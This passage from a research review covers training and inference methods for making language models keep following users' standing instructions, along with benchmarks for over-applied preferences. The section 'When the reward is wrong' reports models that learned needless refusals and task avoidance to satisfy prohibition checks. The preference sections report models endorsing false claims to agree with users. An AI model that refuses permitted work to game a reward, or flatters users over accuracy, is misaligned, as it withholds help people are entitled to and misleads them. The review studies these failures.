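Both rewards give the whole reply a single score, so one stray list also counts against the good gardening advice around it. *Rubrics to Tokens* adds a second model that estimates which tokens make the reply meet or break each constraint, and applies part of the reward to those tokens. When a reply contains a forbidden word, most of this extra penalty falls on that word and the tokens near it. This method did better than the better of the two plain rewards in nearly every comparison, usually by a few points at most, and took 8.5% more computing time.

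### Training on the last reply of a conversation

The Beam recipe trains four behaviors that a user with standing instructions would want:

- continuing to follow an instruction in later replies;
- following an if-then rule only in the situations it covers;
- respecting a lasting rule together with a request about a single reply;
- switching to a new instruction when the user replaces an old one.

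Reflection's researchers started from real user requests in WildChat and generated conversations in which a simulated user introduces, activates or revises instructions. They recorded which constraints were active at the end of each conversation. The model writes only the final reply. A judge sees the active constraints and a limited part of the conversation, and gives the reply a reward of 1 if it meets every constraint.

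The report's account of this training doesn't include a score for persistence. It reports a 24.7% gain on IFBench during reinforcement learning, but attributes this to the single-message tasks. IFBench puts the constraint in the latest message, so the gain doesn't show whether the four behaviors improved.

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a similar recipe from Amazon in *Rufus-Air* and report more results. They trained on 14,000 single messages with two to six checkable constraints each, and on 13,000 conversations averaging 6.1 turns. In these conversations, one model played a user who tried to make the assistant fail by adding instructions, revising earlier ones and introducing distractions. Several other models took turns as the assistant so that the data would not reflect just one model's style.

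The model in training then wrote the final reply and received a reward only if the reply met every requirement. In one example, the user mentions a shellfish allergy in the first turn, and a judge checks that the last reply doesn't recommend dishes with shellfish. Chang and colleagues removed conversations that the model already handled more than 80% of the time, and those that a stronger model failed in all four attempts.

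Training only on the last reply saves compute because it doesn't require simulating a user during training. But the earlier replies come from other models, so the model rarely has to recover from its own lapses. The stored conversations may still contain lapses by those other models, since the simulated user was trying to cause them. When they do, the reward would train the model to follow the instruction rather than copy the lapse.

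### A penalty for obeying revoked rules

A reward that checks only active constraints can't discourage a model from following rules that the user has withdrawn. Yang therefore subtracts a penalty in the lifecycle study, which gives each instruction a status such as active, superseded or revoked:

R = (Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ) − λ × (Σ wⱼoⱼ / Σ wⱼ)

The first fraction covers the active instructions, where vᵢ is the score for following instruction i, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is that instruction's weight. The second fraction covers instructions that the user has replaced or withdrawn, or that have expired, where oⱼ is 1 if the reply still follows instruction j with a score of at least 0.75, and 0 otherwise. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

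The six-turn conversation about prices, which Yang uses to explain the statuses, can serve as an example. At the last turn, the active rules are to keep internal prices secret, reply in English and use a table. The request for Chinese, the request for risk notes and the one-time request for a paragraph no longer apply. Suppose the reply follows all three active rules but adds a risk note. Yang doesn't give a value for λ, but uses 0.2 in a similar score for selecting training data. With that value and equal weights:

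R = 3/3 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.93

Without the penalty, this reply would earn a perfect 1. If the reply instead leaves out the risk note but uses a paragraph where the table should be, it breaks one active rule and follows one expired request:

R = 2/3 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.60

In practice, a rule that the user has revoked gets a larger penalty weight, and a rule that resumes after a temporary exception counts for more on the turn when it resumes. In this example, doubling the weight of the risk note would lower the first score from 0.93 to 0.90.

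The user's request for the internal prices doesn't appear in either fraction because the system prompt overrides it. A reply that reveals the prices already loses points for breaking an active rule.

Yang adds a second reward for the list of statuses that the model writes before answering. This reward compares the list with the correct one and penalizes both wrong and missing entries, so the model gains nothing by listing every possible constraint. Yang also penalizes repetitive reasoning and instructions that the user never gave.

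### Gains, and what caused them

The table compares each trained model with the model it was trained from. It also includes a training method from *ImpRIF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) that rewards a model for the share of constraints it meets.

| Recipe | Starting point | MultiChallenge | A second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rufus-Air (Chang and colleagues) | The same model before this training stage | 31.1% → 55.8% | AdvancedIF: 45.5% → 62.9% |
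| Lifecycle training (Yang) | Qwen3 32B | 44.2% → 50.9% | SEQUOR: 55.8% → 77.3% |
| ImpRIF (Yang and colleagues) | Qwen3 32B | 44.2% → 57.8% | SysBench, unbroken run: 50.4% → 69.2% |

The Rufus-Air gains come from reinforcement learning alone, while the other two recipes also include supervised fine-tuning. He et al. report a smaller gain of 6.7 points on AdvancedIF for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from 2025.

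These are large improvements, but none of the comparisons shows how much the multi-turn training data contributed, because Chang and colleagues trained on single messages and conversations together. Learning to satisfy several constraints in one message could alone raise scores on MultiChallenge. Other training apparently can too: the finished Rufus-Air model scored 65.8%, ten points more than after the instruction-following stage, although the later stages targeted tool use, coding, web search and general reply quality. Training one copy of the model on only the 14,000 single messages and another on the full mixture would separate the effects.

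Yang's results have a similar problem, because the paper doesn't compare the full recipe with versions that leave out the fine-tuning, the reinforcement learning or the penalty. The near-flat SEQUOR curve therefore can't be credited to the penalty, especially because no instruction is revoked in the conversations it is based on.

The ImpRIF study does separate the two training stages. Yang presents ImpRIF as a method for single complex instructions, but its data also includes conversations with rules in the system prompt and others in which the user keeps adding constraints. These conversations may help explain why ImpRIF does better than lifecycle training on MultiChallenge.

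| Test and model | Untrained | Reinforcement learning only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiChallenge, Qwen3 4B | 33.0% | 32.3% | 38.6% | 43.1% |
| MultiChallenge, Qwen3 8B | 37.0% | 36.5% | 44.3% | 48.2% |
| MultiChallenge, Qwen3 32B | 44.2% | 43.4% | 55.1% | 57.8% |
| SysBench, Qwen3 4B | 35.2% | 37.8% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| SysBench, Qwen3 8B | 42.0% | 47.2% | 53.8% | 59.6% |
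| SysBench, Qwen3 32B | 50.4% | 57.6% | 65.4% | 69.2% |

On MultiChallenge, reinforcement learning added 3 to 5 points after fine-tuning but had no benefit on its own at any model size. Each of these differences is small for a test with 273 conversations, but the pattern is the same for all three models. Yang and colleagues think that without fine-tuning, the models rarely produced good reasoning that the reward could reinforce.

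An equation in the *Beam Model Technical Report* fits this explanation. It estimates how fast a behavior spreads during training:

dL/dt ≈ 2κη × g × π(1 − π)

Here π is the share of replies that show the behavior, and L is its log-odds. The advantage g is how much more reward these replies earn than the alternatives, measured in standard deviations, and κη is a constant for the training setup. At the same g, a behavior found in 1% of replies spreads about 25 times more slowly than one found in half of them. A group of 16 replies would usually contain no example of the rarer behavior. If a model almost never follows a ban on bullet points late in a conversation, fine-tuning probably has to make compliance more common before rewarding it has much effect.

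The equation also implies that reinforcement learning leaves a behavior about as common as it was after fine-tuning if the reward neither favors nor discourages it. Reflection's researchers used such forecasts to choose filters and reward changes that reduced unnecessary formatting. This could help users who tell the model not to use lists, because the model would have a weaker habit of writing them.

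Skills learned this way may not carry over to all requests. Reflection trained one model for coding and reasoning and another for conversation, then trained the final Beam model to imitate both. When the researchers put hard reasoning problems into conversational prompts, models sometimes ignored small changes such as a different output format. A model might therefore follow a user's formatting rule in ordinary chat but ignore it when asked for help with mathematics.

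### Who wins when instructions conflict

Another line of training concerns disagreements between the system prompt and the user. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues proposed a fixed priority order, with system messages from the model's provider first, then the user's messages, then text returned by tools such as a search engine. OpenAI later added a level for developers between the system and the user. It usually classes the system prompt that a company writes for its own product as a developer message.

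Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state this order as a rule. They work at OpenAI and are a different team from the one behind RealPref. Start with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and go through the roles from highest to lowest priority. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that role i would accept, then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

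Suppose the developer requires English, and the user asks for French and no bullet points. The model should then reply in English. Taken literally, the formula would also discard the ban on bullet points, because it treats all the user's instructions as one set. But according to the accompanying text, the model should ignore only the instructions that conflict. The rule therefore makes more sense if the model checks each instruction separately, and so replies in English without bullet points.

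The IH-Challenge training tasks are deliberately easy apart from the conflict between instructions. A higher-priority message might require the model to include a certain word or reply in valid JSON (a standard data format), and a short program checks the reply. During training, another model writes lower-priority messages that conflict with this requirement, and adapts them as the trained model improves.

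This training raised the average score of GPT-5-Mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2025, from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. The score rose from 84% to 95% on conversations where the user conflicted with the system message, but stayed at 86% where the developer conflicted with the system message.

Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026; not the ConsistentChat team), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, trained on a kind of conflict they found missing from IH-Challenge. They distinguish goals, such as summarizing a paper, from constraints, such as using exactly three bullets. In their 9,544 examples, the system message and the user's message each contain a request to do something to the other's text. In one example, the system message contains an instruction to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the user asks the model to swap upper and lower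 case in the system message. The model should tag the user's message without carrying out the request inside it.

They used preference tuning rather than reinforcement learning, treating the correct output as the better reply and the output the user asked for as the worse one. They measured the conflict resistance rate, which is a model's score with a conflict divided by its score on the same task without one. The rate rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5 9B and 19.4 points for Gemma 4 12B, on tests that look nothing like the training examples. Adding the new examples to an existing set of conflicts improved on the existing set alone by 18.0 and 10.5 points.

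### Does this help with an uncontested preference?

Usually nothing in the conversation conflicts with a user's standing instruction. In the garden conversation, for example, nobody tells the model to use bullet points, so a model that knows exactly whose instructions take priority in a conflict could still stop following the standing instruction.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that resisting a competing instruction and performing well without one are largely separate skills. Their training made the models much better at resisting competing instructions but hardly changed their average score on eight tests without conflicts, including IFEval and conflict-free versions of the four priority tests. That average rose by 1.7 points for the Qwen model and fell by 1.1 for the Gemma model. Scores without a conflict may already have been high, which would leave less room for improvement.

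The IH-Challenge results are somewhat more encouraging for developers. GPT-5-Mini improved from 92% to 96% on System-IFEval, which puts ordinary constraints in the system prompt, and from 88% to 95% on the test with distracting examples. The second result is relevant to persistence because earlier text can interfere with a rule even without contradicting it.

The evidence is less favorable for users' own preferences, which rank below everything the provider and the developer write in the priority order. If most training examples reward a model for setting the user's message aside, it might learn to give such messages less weight in general. After IH-Challenge training, GPT-5-Mini's win rate against an older OpenAI model on realistic ChatGPT questions fell from 71% to 66%, and its score for users' style preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. These small declines could have other causes, and neither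 measure tests standing instructions. A direct test would give the model a user preference that nothing opposes and measure per-turn accuracy before and after the training.

Conflict training can also be part of a broader training program. In some Rufus-Air conversations, the model must keep following a system prompt even when the user challenges it. Others test whether the model remembers the user's own requests.

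### When the reward is wrong

A reward for following prohibitions can encourage needless refusals. A refusal contains no bullet points and recommends no shellfish, so it passes checks for both prohibitions without helping the user. The IH-Challenge study measured a related problem by leaving out training tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden and refusing counts as a failure. Without these tasks, the model's average score on conflicts rose from 94.1% to 95.7%. But its score on harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

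Chang and colleagues dealt with this by reducing the number of conversations in which the right reply is to decline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a second check for its single-message tasks. A reply earns the reward only if a program confirms that it meets the constraint and a judge confirms that it answers the request. When the program was the only check, the model learned to avoid the task.

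The choice of criteria can also make a model's replies worse. When Chang and colleagues added about ten optional criteria per conversation, the model began to write long, repetitive replies that covered as many of them as possible. With only necessary criteria, its replies became shorter during training.

Judge mistakes matter more under the all-or-nothing reward, because they add up as the number of criteria grows. If errors were independent and occurred at the rate of SEQUOR's judge, a perfect reply would earn the reward 71% of the time in an average Rufus-Air conversation, which has 2.7 criteria, but only about 6% of the time in Beam's many-constraint tasks, which have 22. The per-constraint reward for the same reply would average 0.88 in both cases. These random errors mostly slow learning. A consistent error is worse, because the model learns to avoid a kind of correct reply.

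He and colleagues therefore trained a judge model on human verdicts instead of using an ordinary model, and added criteria meant to catch replies that exploit the reward.

Yang found that most of the judges' mistakes were scores of 0.25 or 0.5, so only a score of 0.75 or more counts as obeying an inactive instruction. Without this threshold, 77.8% of turns with 18 inactive instructions were rejected from the training data because of judge errors alone, compared with none when it was applied.

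## Reminders and attention adjustments while the model is answering

People who can't retrain a chat model can still change the text it's given, and anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can also change how it computes each reply. Researchers designed several of these remedies to counteract attention dilution, so the results are also evidence about what causes drift.

### Repeating the system prompt

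Li and colleagues repeated the whole system prompt before some or all of the user's messages, hiding the copies from the user. They set how often this happened with a probability between 0 and 1.

Anyone who controls the text sent to the model can repeat instructions, but the copies take up context. Repeating a 2,000-token system prompt before each of 20 messages adds 40,000 tokens, which then count toward the input of every later reply. Repeating only "never use bullet points" would add about a hundred tokens. A reminder to consider earlier instructions is also short, but the model still has to find those instructions. In PrefEval, such reminders helped most models far less after 300 turns than after ten.

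### Amplifying the prompt's effect

Classifier-free guidance runs the model twice for each new token, once with the system prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

log p̂(w) = log p₀(w) + α × [log p₁(w) − log p₀(w)]

Here p₁(w) is the probability of token w given the system prompt and the conversation, and p₀(w) is its probability given the conversation alone. The strength α is 1 for ordinary generation and higher for guidance. The software then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

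Guidance can only multiply an effect that the prompt still has. Suppose again that "never use bullet points" lowers the log-odds of starting a list by 6 early in a conversation and by 0.5 later, and that the model would otherwise answer with a list half the time. Setting α = 2 doubles these reductions to 12 and 1, so late in the conversation the chance of a list falls only from 38% to 27%.

The second run roughly doubles the computation. Guidance also requires control over how the software picks each token, which users of a chat product don't have.

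### Forcing more attention onto the prompt

Split-softmax changes the attention weights directly. Let π be the total weight that an attention head gives to the system prompt, and let k be a number between 0 and 1. Each weight a then becomes:

a′ = a × πᵏ / π for tokens in the system prompt

a′ = a × (1 − πᵏ) / (1 − π) for all other tokens

The prompt's share of attention rises from π to πᵏ, and the attention weights still add up to one. If the share is 0.04 and k is 0.5, the new share is 0.20. Each prompt token's weight is multiplied by five, and every other token's weight shrinks by about a sixth (0.80/0.96 = 0.83).

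Split-softmax increases the system prompt's share of attention but does not guarantee a minimum share, although Leins and colleagues say it does. The boosted share still falls when the original share falls, but by a smaller proportion. If the original share falls from 16% to 4%, for example, the boosted share falls from 40% to 20%.

Split-softmax preserves the proportions within the prompt, so some of the extra attention may also be wasted on the first token, which is often a sink. If that token held three of the prompt's original four percentage points of attention, it would get 15 of the new 20. Xiang avoided this in the forgetting experiments by leaving the first token out of the boost.

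Split-softmax uses no extra context and little extra computation, but it requires changing the attention calculation, so only a model's developer or people running an open-weight model can use it.

### The three remedies at equal cost

All three remedies can damage a model's other abilities, so a fair comparison has to hold that damage constant. Li and colleagues measured the damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They asked Llama 2 70B some MMLU questions partway through the conversations and varied the strength of each remedy. They then compared compliance at settings that lowered the MMLU score by about the same amount.

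Guidance worked very well in the first round but did not hold up in longer conversations, as expected from its formula if the prompt's effect fades. Split-softmax did better than repetition early on but worse later. Averaged over the whole conversation, it could match repetition without using extra context. It also reached higher compliance, but with a larger loss on MMLU. These results come from 20 pairings of five system prompts on a single 2023 model.

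Mu and colleagues got a different ranking with Llama models from 2024. Split-softmax gave little improvement in any configuration, including those limited to certain middle layers. Guidance helped Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on most tests but did little for the version the researchers had preference-tuned. They suggest that guidance amplifies the model's existing ability to follow the system prompt. Preference tuning may already have strengthened that ability, leaving less for guidance to improve.

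The weak results for split-softmax suggest that inattention to the prompt wasn't the main reason for failures in short conversations. They don't show that split-softmax fails against drift, because most of these tests involve only short conversations.

### How large the boost should be

Later methods set the boost differently. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) adds the same constant to the attention score of every instruction token, in all layers and heads. Across 15 tasks, this did at least as well as prompting and earlier steering methods. According to the paper, too large a boost can suppress other context the reply needs. In *Spotlight Your Instructions*, Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025) let the user mark the important parts of a prompt, and their method adjusts the share of attention those parts get as the model writes. They report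 better compliance without a loss of performance.

Xiang's boost grows with the length of the context to cancel dilution. The table shows how three boosts would change an instruction's share of attention if attention were otherwise uniform. The constant boost multiplies each instruction token's weight by 6 before rescaling, which matches split-softmax when the instruction's share starts at 4%.

| Share without a boost | Split-softmax, k = 0.5 | Xiang's boost at half strength | Constant boost |
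|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 4% | 20% | 17% | 20% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 6% |

Compared with the other boosts, the constant boost gives the instruction more attention early in a conversation, when a boost is least needed, and less attention late. If dilution were the main cause of drift, we would expect a growing boost to work better than the constant one in long conversations.

### Xiang's test with French replies

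Xiang tested this on two small Qwen2.5 chat models with the system prompt "answer only in French". In single replies of 2,048 tokens, the growing boost at half strength raised the share of replies written entirely in French from 31% to 94% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, depending on the boost. A constant boost of the same average size worked equally well.

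The extra attention also raised the share of the larger model's replies that discussed the instruction in their second half, from 19% to between 56% and 69%. The fixed reply length probably contributed, because much of this discussion was filler that the model wrote after its story had ended.

The larger model also took part in eight-turn conversations in which the user kept asking, in English, for the next chapter of a story:

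| Boost | Conversations entirely in French | French share of the last three replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 81–87% after the first turn |
| Growing, weaker | 84% | 90% |
| Constant, weaker | 84% | 94% |
| Growing, stronger | 91% | 96% |
| Constant, stronger | 88% | 94% |

With 32 conversations per condition, the gap between 78% and 91% is only four conversations, and Xiang treats the differences as trends. The extra echoing of the instruction was mostly in the first reply, and later replies echoed it no more than they did without a boost. There was more extra echoing with the constant boost, as we would expect from the additional attention it gives early on. Replies were also about 10% shorter.

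Xiang concludes that extra attention to the instruction helps, and that how the boost changes with context length doesn't matter. But this test could hardly have detected a difference, because the stronger growing boost was only a quarter of full strength. It would multiply an instruction token's weight by 1.8 when the context is 10 times as long as the prompt, and by 3.2 when it is 100 times as long. A constant boost with the same average over that range would multiply the weight by about 2.6 throughout.

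Weak boosts reduce quality modestly. On text unrelated to the prompt, a half-strength boost raised Pythia-160m's perplexity by 2.6%, compared with 16% at full strength. In a small preliminary run on text the model had written in response to the prompt, the half-strength boost raised perplexity by only 1.3%. A boosted ban on bullet points may therefore do little harm when the model is writing an article, but more when it is solving an equation.

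### When to intervene, and what to say

Leins and colleagues had models play students with ADHD and compared reminders that differed in timing and wording. In each of 1,200 conversations, four model judges rated how strongly the student showed 18 symptoms after every four messages, for a total score between 0 and 54.

In some conditions, the software inserted text after messages 8, 16 and 24. In others, it inserted it whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. The text was the full character description, an instruction that another model wrote about the symptoms that had changed, or a two-sentence reminder to follow the system prompt.

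| Inserted text | Timing | Average score, first → last | Reduction in the rate of decline after message 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 → 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder | Fixed | 26.9 → 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | After drift | 26.6 → 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed | 26.3 → 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | After drift | 26.2 → 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction | After drift | 26.6 → 18.9 | 87% |

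The 87% figure excludes the decline that happened before the interventions could have any effect. Over the whole conversation, the score fell by 7.7 points with specific instructions and by 19.9 points without intervention, so the instructions prevented about 61% of the decline.

Waiting for drift before intervening had no consistent advantage over the fixed schedule. It also took more interventions, with the median conversation receiving five short reminders or four full descriptions, compared with three on the fixed schedule. The user also sees the lapse before the system acts.

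Each insertion lasted for only one reply, so it took up little context, but on the fixed schedule only 3 of the student's 14 replies included one. When an insertion came between two ratings, the score rose by 0.82 points with the full description and fell by 0.55 with the reminder. Without an insertion, it fell by about 5 points on average, though that figure includes the drop at the start of the conversation. In separate runs, increasing the number of insertions from three to five helped only slightly.

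The specific instructions were more effective than the full description, even though the description contains everything the character needs. Leins and colleagues suggest that the model may retain the description but fail to act on the part relevant to a given situation. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the model that wrote the instructions had scores for the same 18 symptoms that the researchers used to measure success. Its instructions were also meant to restore the student's behavior at the first rating, which may not have matched the description.

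This kind of monitoring takes a lot of computation, since it runs four judges after every four messages and uses another model to write the instruction. For a ban on bullet points, a short program could detect them and insert a fixed sentence such as "Your last reply contained a list, so write the next one in paragraphs".

Asking a model to check its own work is simpler, but it takes a second round of generation. Mu and colleagues asked their fine-tuned Llama 3 models to edit each draft reply to follow the system prompt better, and the results were mixed.

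### Keeping instructions apart from old conversation

Another approach is to store lasting instructions separately and show the model less of the old conversation. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, REA, which shares its main example with *Rhea* and appears to be a later version of it.

For each new message, REA does the following:

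1. A small classifier decides whether the message contains a lasting instruction. If it does, REA adds the message to a list at the start of the context.
2. REA measures how similar the message is to each of the model's old replies.
3. It includes the full text of the most similar exchanges. For moderately similar ones, it keeps the user's words and replaces the reply with eight vectors that summarize it. It leaves out the rest.

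REA doesn't leave the model entirely unchanged. Hong and colleagues trained two small sets of additional weights on 40,000 conversations, one to compress replies and the other to read the compressed versions. They built the system mainly on Mistral 7B, an older open model, and tested several versions on conversations with a lasting instruction:

| Version | Instruction score |
|---|---|
| Original model with the full history | 5.76 |
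| Compressed replies | 7.37 |
| Compressed replies, with exchanges selected by similarity | 1.95 |
| The same, plus the separate list of instructions | 8.18 |

The separate list helps less than the rise from 1.95 to 8.18 suggests. "Keep all answers under 200 words" has little in common with a question about sports, so selection by similarity probably removed the instruction from the context, and the list put it back. The full system gained 2.42 points over the original model, and compressing the replies achieved two-thirds of that gain without the list.

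Old replies seem to interfere with compliance. A version of REA that kept all of them scored 6.63, and one that discarded all of them scored 7.89. Discarding them could help by reducing imitation, dilution, or both.

In conversations of more than 60 turns, REA cut the average response time from 27.3 to 9.4 seconds and raised a judge's quality score from 6.32 to 7.36 out of 10. In two-turn conversations, it was about 12% slower and no better.

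Its weak point is the classifier, which missed about 11% of lasting instructions in a test. About 38% of the messages it flagged were not lasting instructions. Hong and colleagues consider misses the more serious error because omitting the real instructions lowered the score to about 2.0, while adding one irrelevant message lowered it only to about 7.7. The classifier's prompt describes lasting instructions in terms of style, format, length and language, so the classifier might not recognize "I am vegetarian" as one.

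The published update rule only adds to the list. If a user bans bullet points and later lifts the ban, the original instruction stays at the start of every context, which could make the model more likely to keep following it.

### What a working remedy says about the cause

Boosting attention to an instruction can greatly reduce drift even if the designers of the boost were wrong to blame attention dilution. In the earlier example of a model that imitates its own replies, compliance settles at 83% without any dilution. If the boost raised the compliance rate after a compliant reply from 98% to 99.5% and changed nothing else, compliance would settle at 95%.

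Repetition is even harder to interpret because it increases the instruction's share of attention, puts a copy close to the reply, and signals that the instruction still matters. It worked better than split-softmax late in the conversations Li and colleagues tested, which suggests that the share of attention isn't all that matters. But the experiment can't separate the other two effects.

The weak performance of guidance late in a conversation is somewhat more informative, since it suggests that the prompt was making less difference to the next token by then. But this could happen without forgetting. If all the earlier replies are in French, the model will probably continue in French even without the system prompt, so guidance has little difference to amplify.

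A stronger test of dilution would raise the instruction's share of attention at turn 20 to its level at turn 1. If compliance still stayed below its turn-1 level, dilution could not be the only cause of the decline. A second condition would leave attention unadjusted and replace the model's earlier lapses with compliant replies of the same length, to measure how much of the decline comes from the model imitating those lapses.

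## Preferences applied where they do not belong

A user who enjoys jokes and emojis in everyday chat may save that taste as a custom instruction, then ask the model to write to a court clerk for more time to file a document. A letter full of jokes would comply with the instruction and embarrass the user. Over-application is the use of a stored preference in a situation where it is irrelevant, outdated or unsuitable. It takes several forms:

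- **Irrelevant:** a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS, and the explanation brings in recipes.
- **Repetitive:** the model steers every answer back to the same hobby.
- **Outdated:** the model keeps planning around a cruise after the trip is over. Unlike a revoked instruction, such a preference can lapse without the user withdrawing it.
- **Unsuitable for the audience:** the jokes reach the court clerk.
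- **Agreement in place of accuracy:** the model endorses a mistaken claim because it fits what the model knows about the user.

### What a compliance score leaves out

PrefEval contains only questions to which the stored preference applies, so a model that forced the preference into every reply could get a perfect score. A reward for compliance has the same blind spot if every training conversation calls for the instruction. To detect over-application, a test also needs situations in which the right reply leaves the preference out. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, combine the two cases in one measure:

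selectivity = (rate of use where the preference fits) − (rate of use where it doesn't)

A model that always uses the preference scores 100 − 100 = 0, and so does a model that never uses it.

In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured both rates on formal messages. They invented ten users, each with about 150 stored facts and five preferences: a role for the model to play, a format, a tone, a habit such as using emojis, and a nickname. The models wrote 39 messages for each user, to recipients such as a tax agent or a bank loan officer. Three of the researchers independently decided which preferences suited each message. Bold formatting may help a tax agent, for example, but a humorous tone won't. The team kept only the cases on which all three agreed. On average, 1.7 of the five preferences suited a message.

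A model judge then checked whether each preference appeared in the message. The table shows the four largest of the ten models, with the standard prompt and with an added instruction to include suitable preferences and leave out unsuitable ones:

| Model | Used where it fits | Used where it doesn't | Fits, added instruction | Doesn't fit, added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 86.5% | 84.9% | 12.8% |
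| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.9% | 53.0% | 84.8% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 61.2% | 84.8% | 40.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 41.0% | 86.6% | 21.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro ranked first of the ten models on compliance and GPT-5.2 ranked fifth, only 1.4 points behind. But Gemini applied unsuitable preferences more than twice as often as GPT-5.2, a difference that a test of compliance alone would not have shown. One model opened a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" All ten models could list the user's preferences when asked, so recall wasn't the problem.

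Unsuitable preferences can also interfere with the task. With preferences in memory, the judge's rating of how fully Gemini's messages completed the task fell from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 5, while GPT-5.2's rating hardly changed.

### Do models that comply better also over-apply more?

Yoon and colleagues conclude that models that apply suitable preferences more often also apply unsuitable ones more often, but the comparison between models is weak evidence for this. Across the ten models, the correlation between the two rates is about 0.5, and most of it comes from Mistral 7B, which had the lowest rates for both suitable preferences (50%) and unsuitable ones (38%). Without that model, the correlation is below 0.1. Six models applied suitable preferences at nearly the same rate (86–89%), but their rates for unsuitable ones ranged from 41% to 86%.

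Comparing versions of the same model is more informative. In both model families the researchers compared this way, the version that reasons before answering used more of both the suitable and the unsuitable preferences. Reasoning seems to have made the models follow everything in memory more thoroughly. With the added instruction, however, the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B did better than the ordinary version on both measures.

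With the added instruction, models can also avoid most over-application while still using suitable preferences nearly as often. Gemini's use of unsuitable preferences fell by 74 points, and its use of suitable ones fell by only 4. But the researchers had removed borderline cases, and a general instruction to be selective probably works best when the right choice is obvious.

### One request in two situations

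In BenchPreS, the preferences that fit a message differ from those that don't, so a model may just handle bold type better than humor. Lu and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the preference and the wording of the request fixed and changing only the situation. In one of their 1,227 pairs, the user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market stall. The user has plenty of credit in the first situation, but only enough for the self-serve urn in the second.

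Each model faced the pairs in two ways. It first chose among four prepared replies, of which one followed the preference, two departed from it and one was off topic. In a separate run, it wrote its own answer. The table gives results for four of the eight models:

| Model | Both choices right | Both written answers right | Preference used in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
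| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

The first two columns are scored differently, so the gap between them is approximate. But even on pairs where a model had made both choices correctly, it used the preference in both of its written answers 72–92% of the time. The prepared replies may help by showing the model that it can set the preference aside.

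Some of these failures are debatable. Opus 5 chose the urn coffee from the list, but in its own answer it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop. The judge counted this as a failure because the advice didn't work within the user's credit, but someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might prefer it. The judge also counted implicit reliance on a preference as use, so the last column looks worse than it would if only explicit references counted.

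A stricter prompt helped less here than in BenchPreS, where the cue that a preference doesn't belong is more obvious (the name of a court clerk rather than a shortage of credit). Here, the stricter prompt lowered GPT-6 Astra's rate of using the preference in both answers from 71.0% to 54.0% and raised its success rate from 17.9% to 26.8%.

Filtering memories by topic wouldn't solve the problem either. A preference about coffee is relevant to a coffee order whether or not the user can afford it. In 98.6% of pairs, a relevance filter let the preference through in both situations.

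### Deciding correctly, then writing something else

*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) studied the gap between judging and writing more closely. On BenchPreS, Gemma 4 31B, an open model, correctly rejected 99% of the unsuitable preferences when its only task was to label each one "Apply" or "Suppress". When it wrote the message instead, a judge scored its use of those same preferences at 9.4 out of 10.

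The researchers then had models label the preferences before answering, which reduced the use of unsuitable preferences for every model on every test. On BenchPreS, the judge's score for Qwen3.5 27B's use of unsuitable preferences fell from 9.5 to 3.1, while its score for using suitable ones stayed at about 8. Gemma's score for unsuitable preferences fell to 1.8, but it also used suitable preferences less.

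The labels themselves got worse when an answer had to follow. Ministral 3 8B, a small model, correctly rejected 84% of unsuitable preferences when it only labeled them and 19% when it also had to write. To find out why, Jang and colleagues calculated a score for each preference i from the probabilities the model gave to the two labels:

sᵢ = log p(Apply) − log p(Suppress)

A positive score means the model favors applying the preference. Adding an instruction to write an answer raised the scores, but suitable preferences still tended to score higher than unsuitable ones. Suppose an unsuitable preference scores −1 and a suitable one +3. If the instruction adds 2 to both, they score +1 and +5, and the model applies both although it still ranks them correctly. The researchers estimated a constant on separate examples and subtracted it from the scores, which reduced the use of unsuitable preferences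 and preserved most of the use of suitable ones.

This suggests that the models encode more information about when a preference applies than they use in their replies. Raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning budget left its over-application of preferences essentially unchanged. The correction also requires access to the model's probabilities, whereas any developer can have a model label the preferences first.

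Training could address the problem directly by rewarding models for applying preferences only where they belong. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* takes a step in this direction by training a reward model on users' own judgments of whether and how their memories should shape a reply.

### Irrelevant and repeated preferences

Memory systems make over-application more likely when they supply preferences that have nothing to do with the request. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, built 1,700 questions around 20 users with long conversation histories. Some questions had no connection to the user's interests, some only appeared to, and others invited the model to agree with a false fact, an invented memory or the user's side of a moral dispute. About half of the test measured repetition, by comparing a model's answers to different questions about the same interest:

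repetition score = 1 − average similarity between the answers

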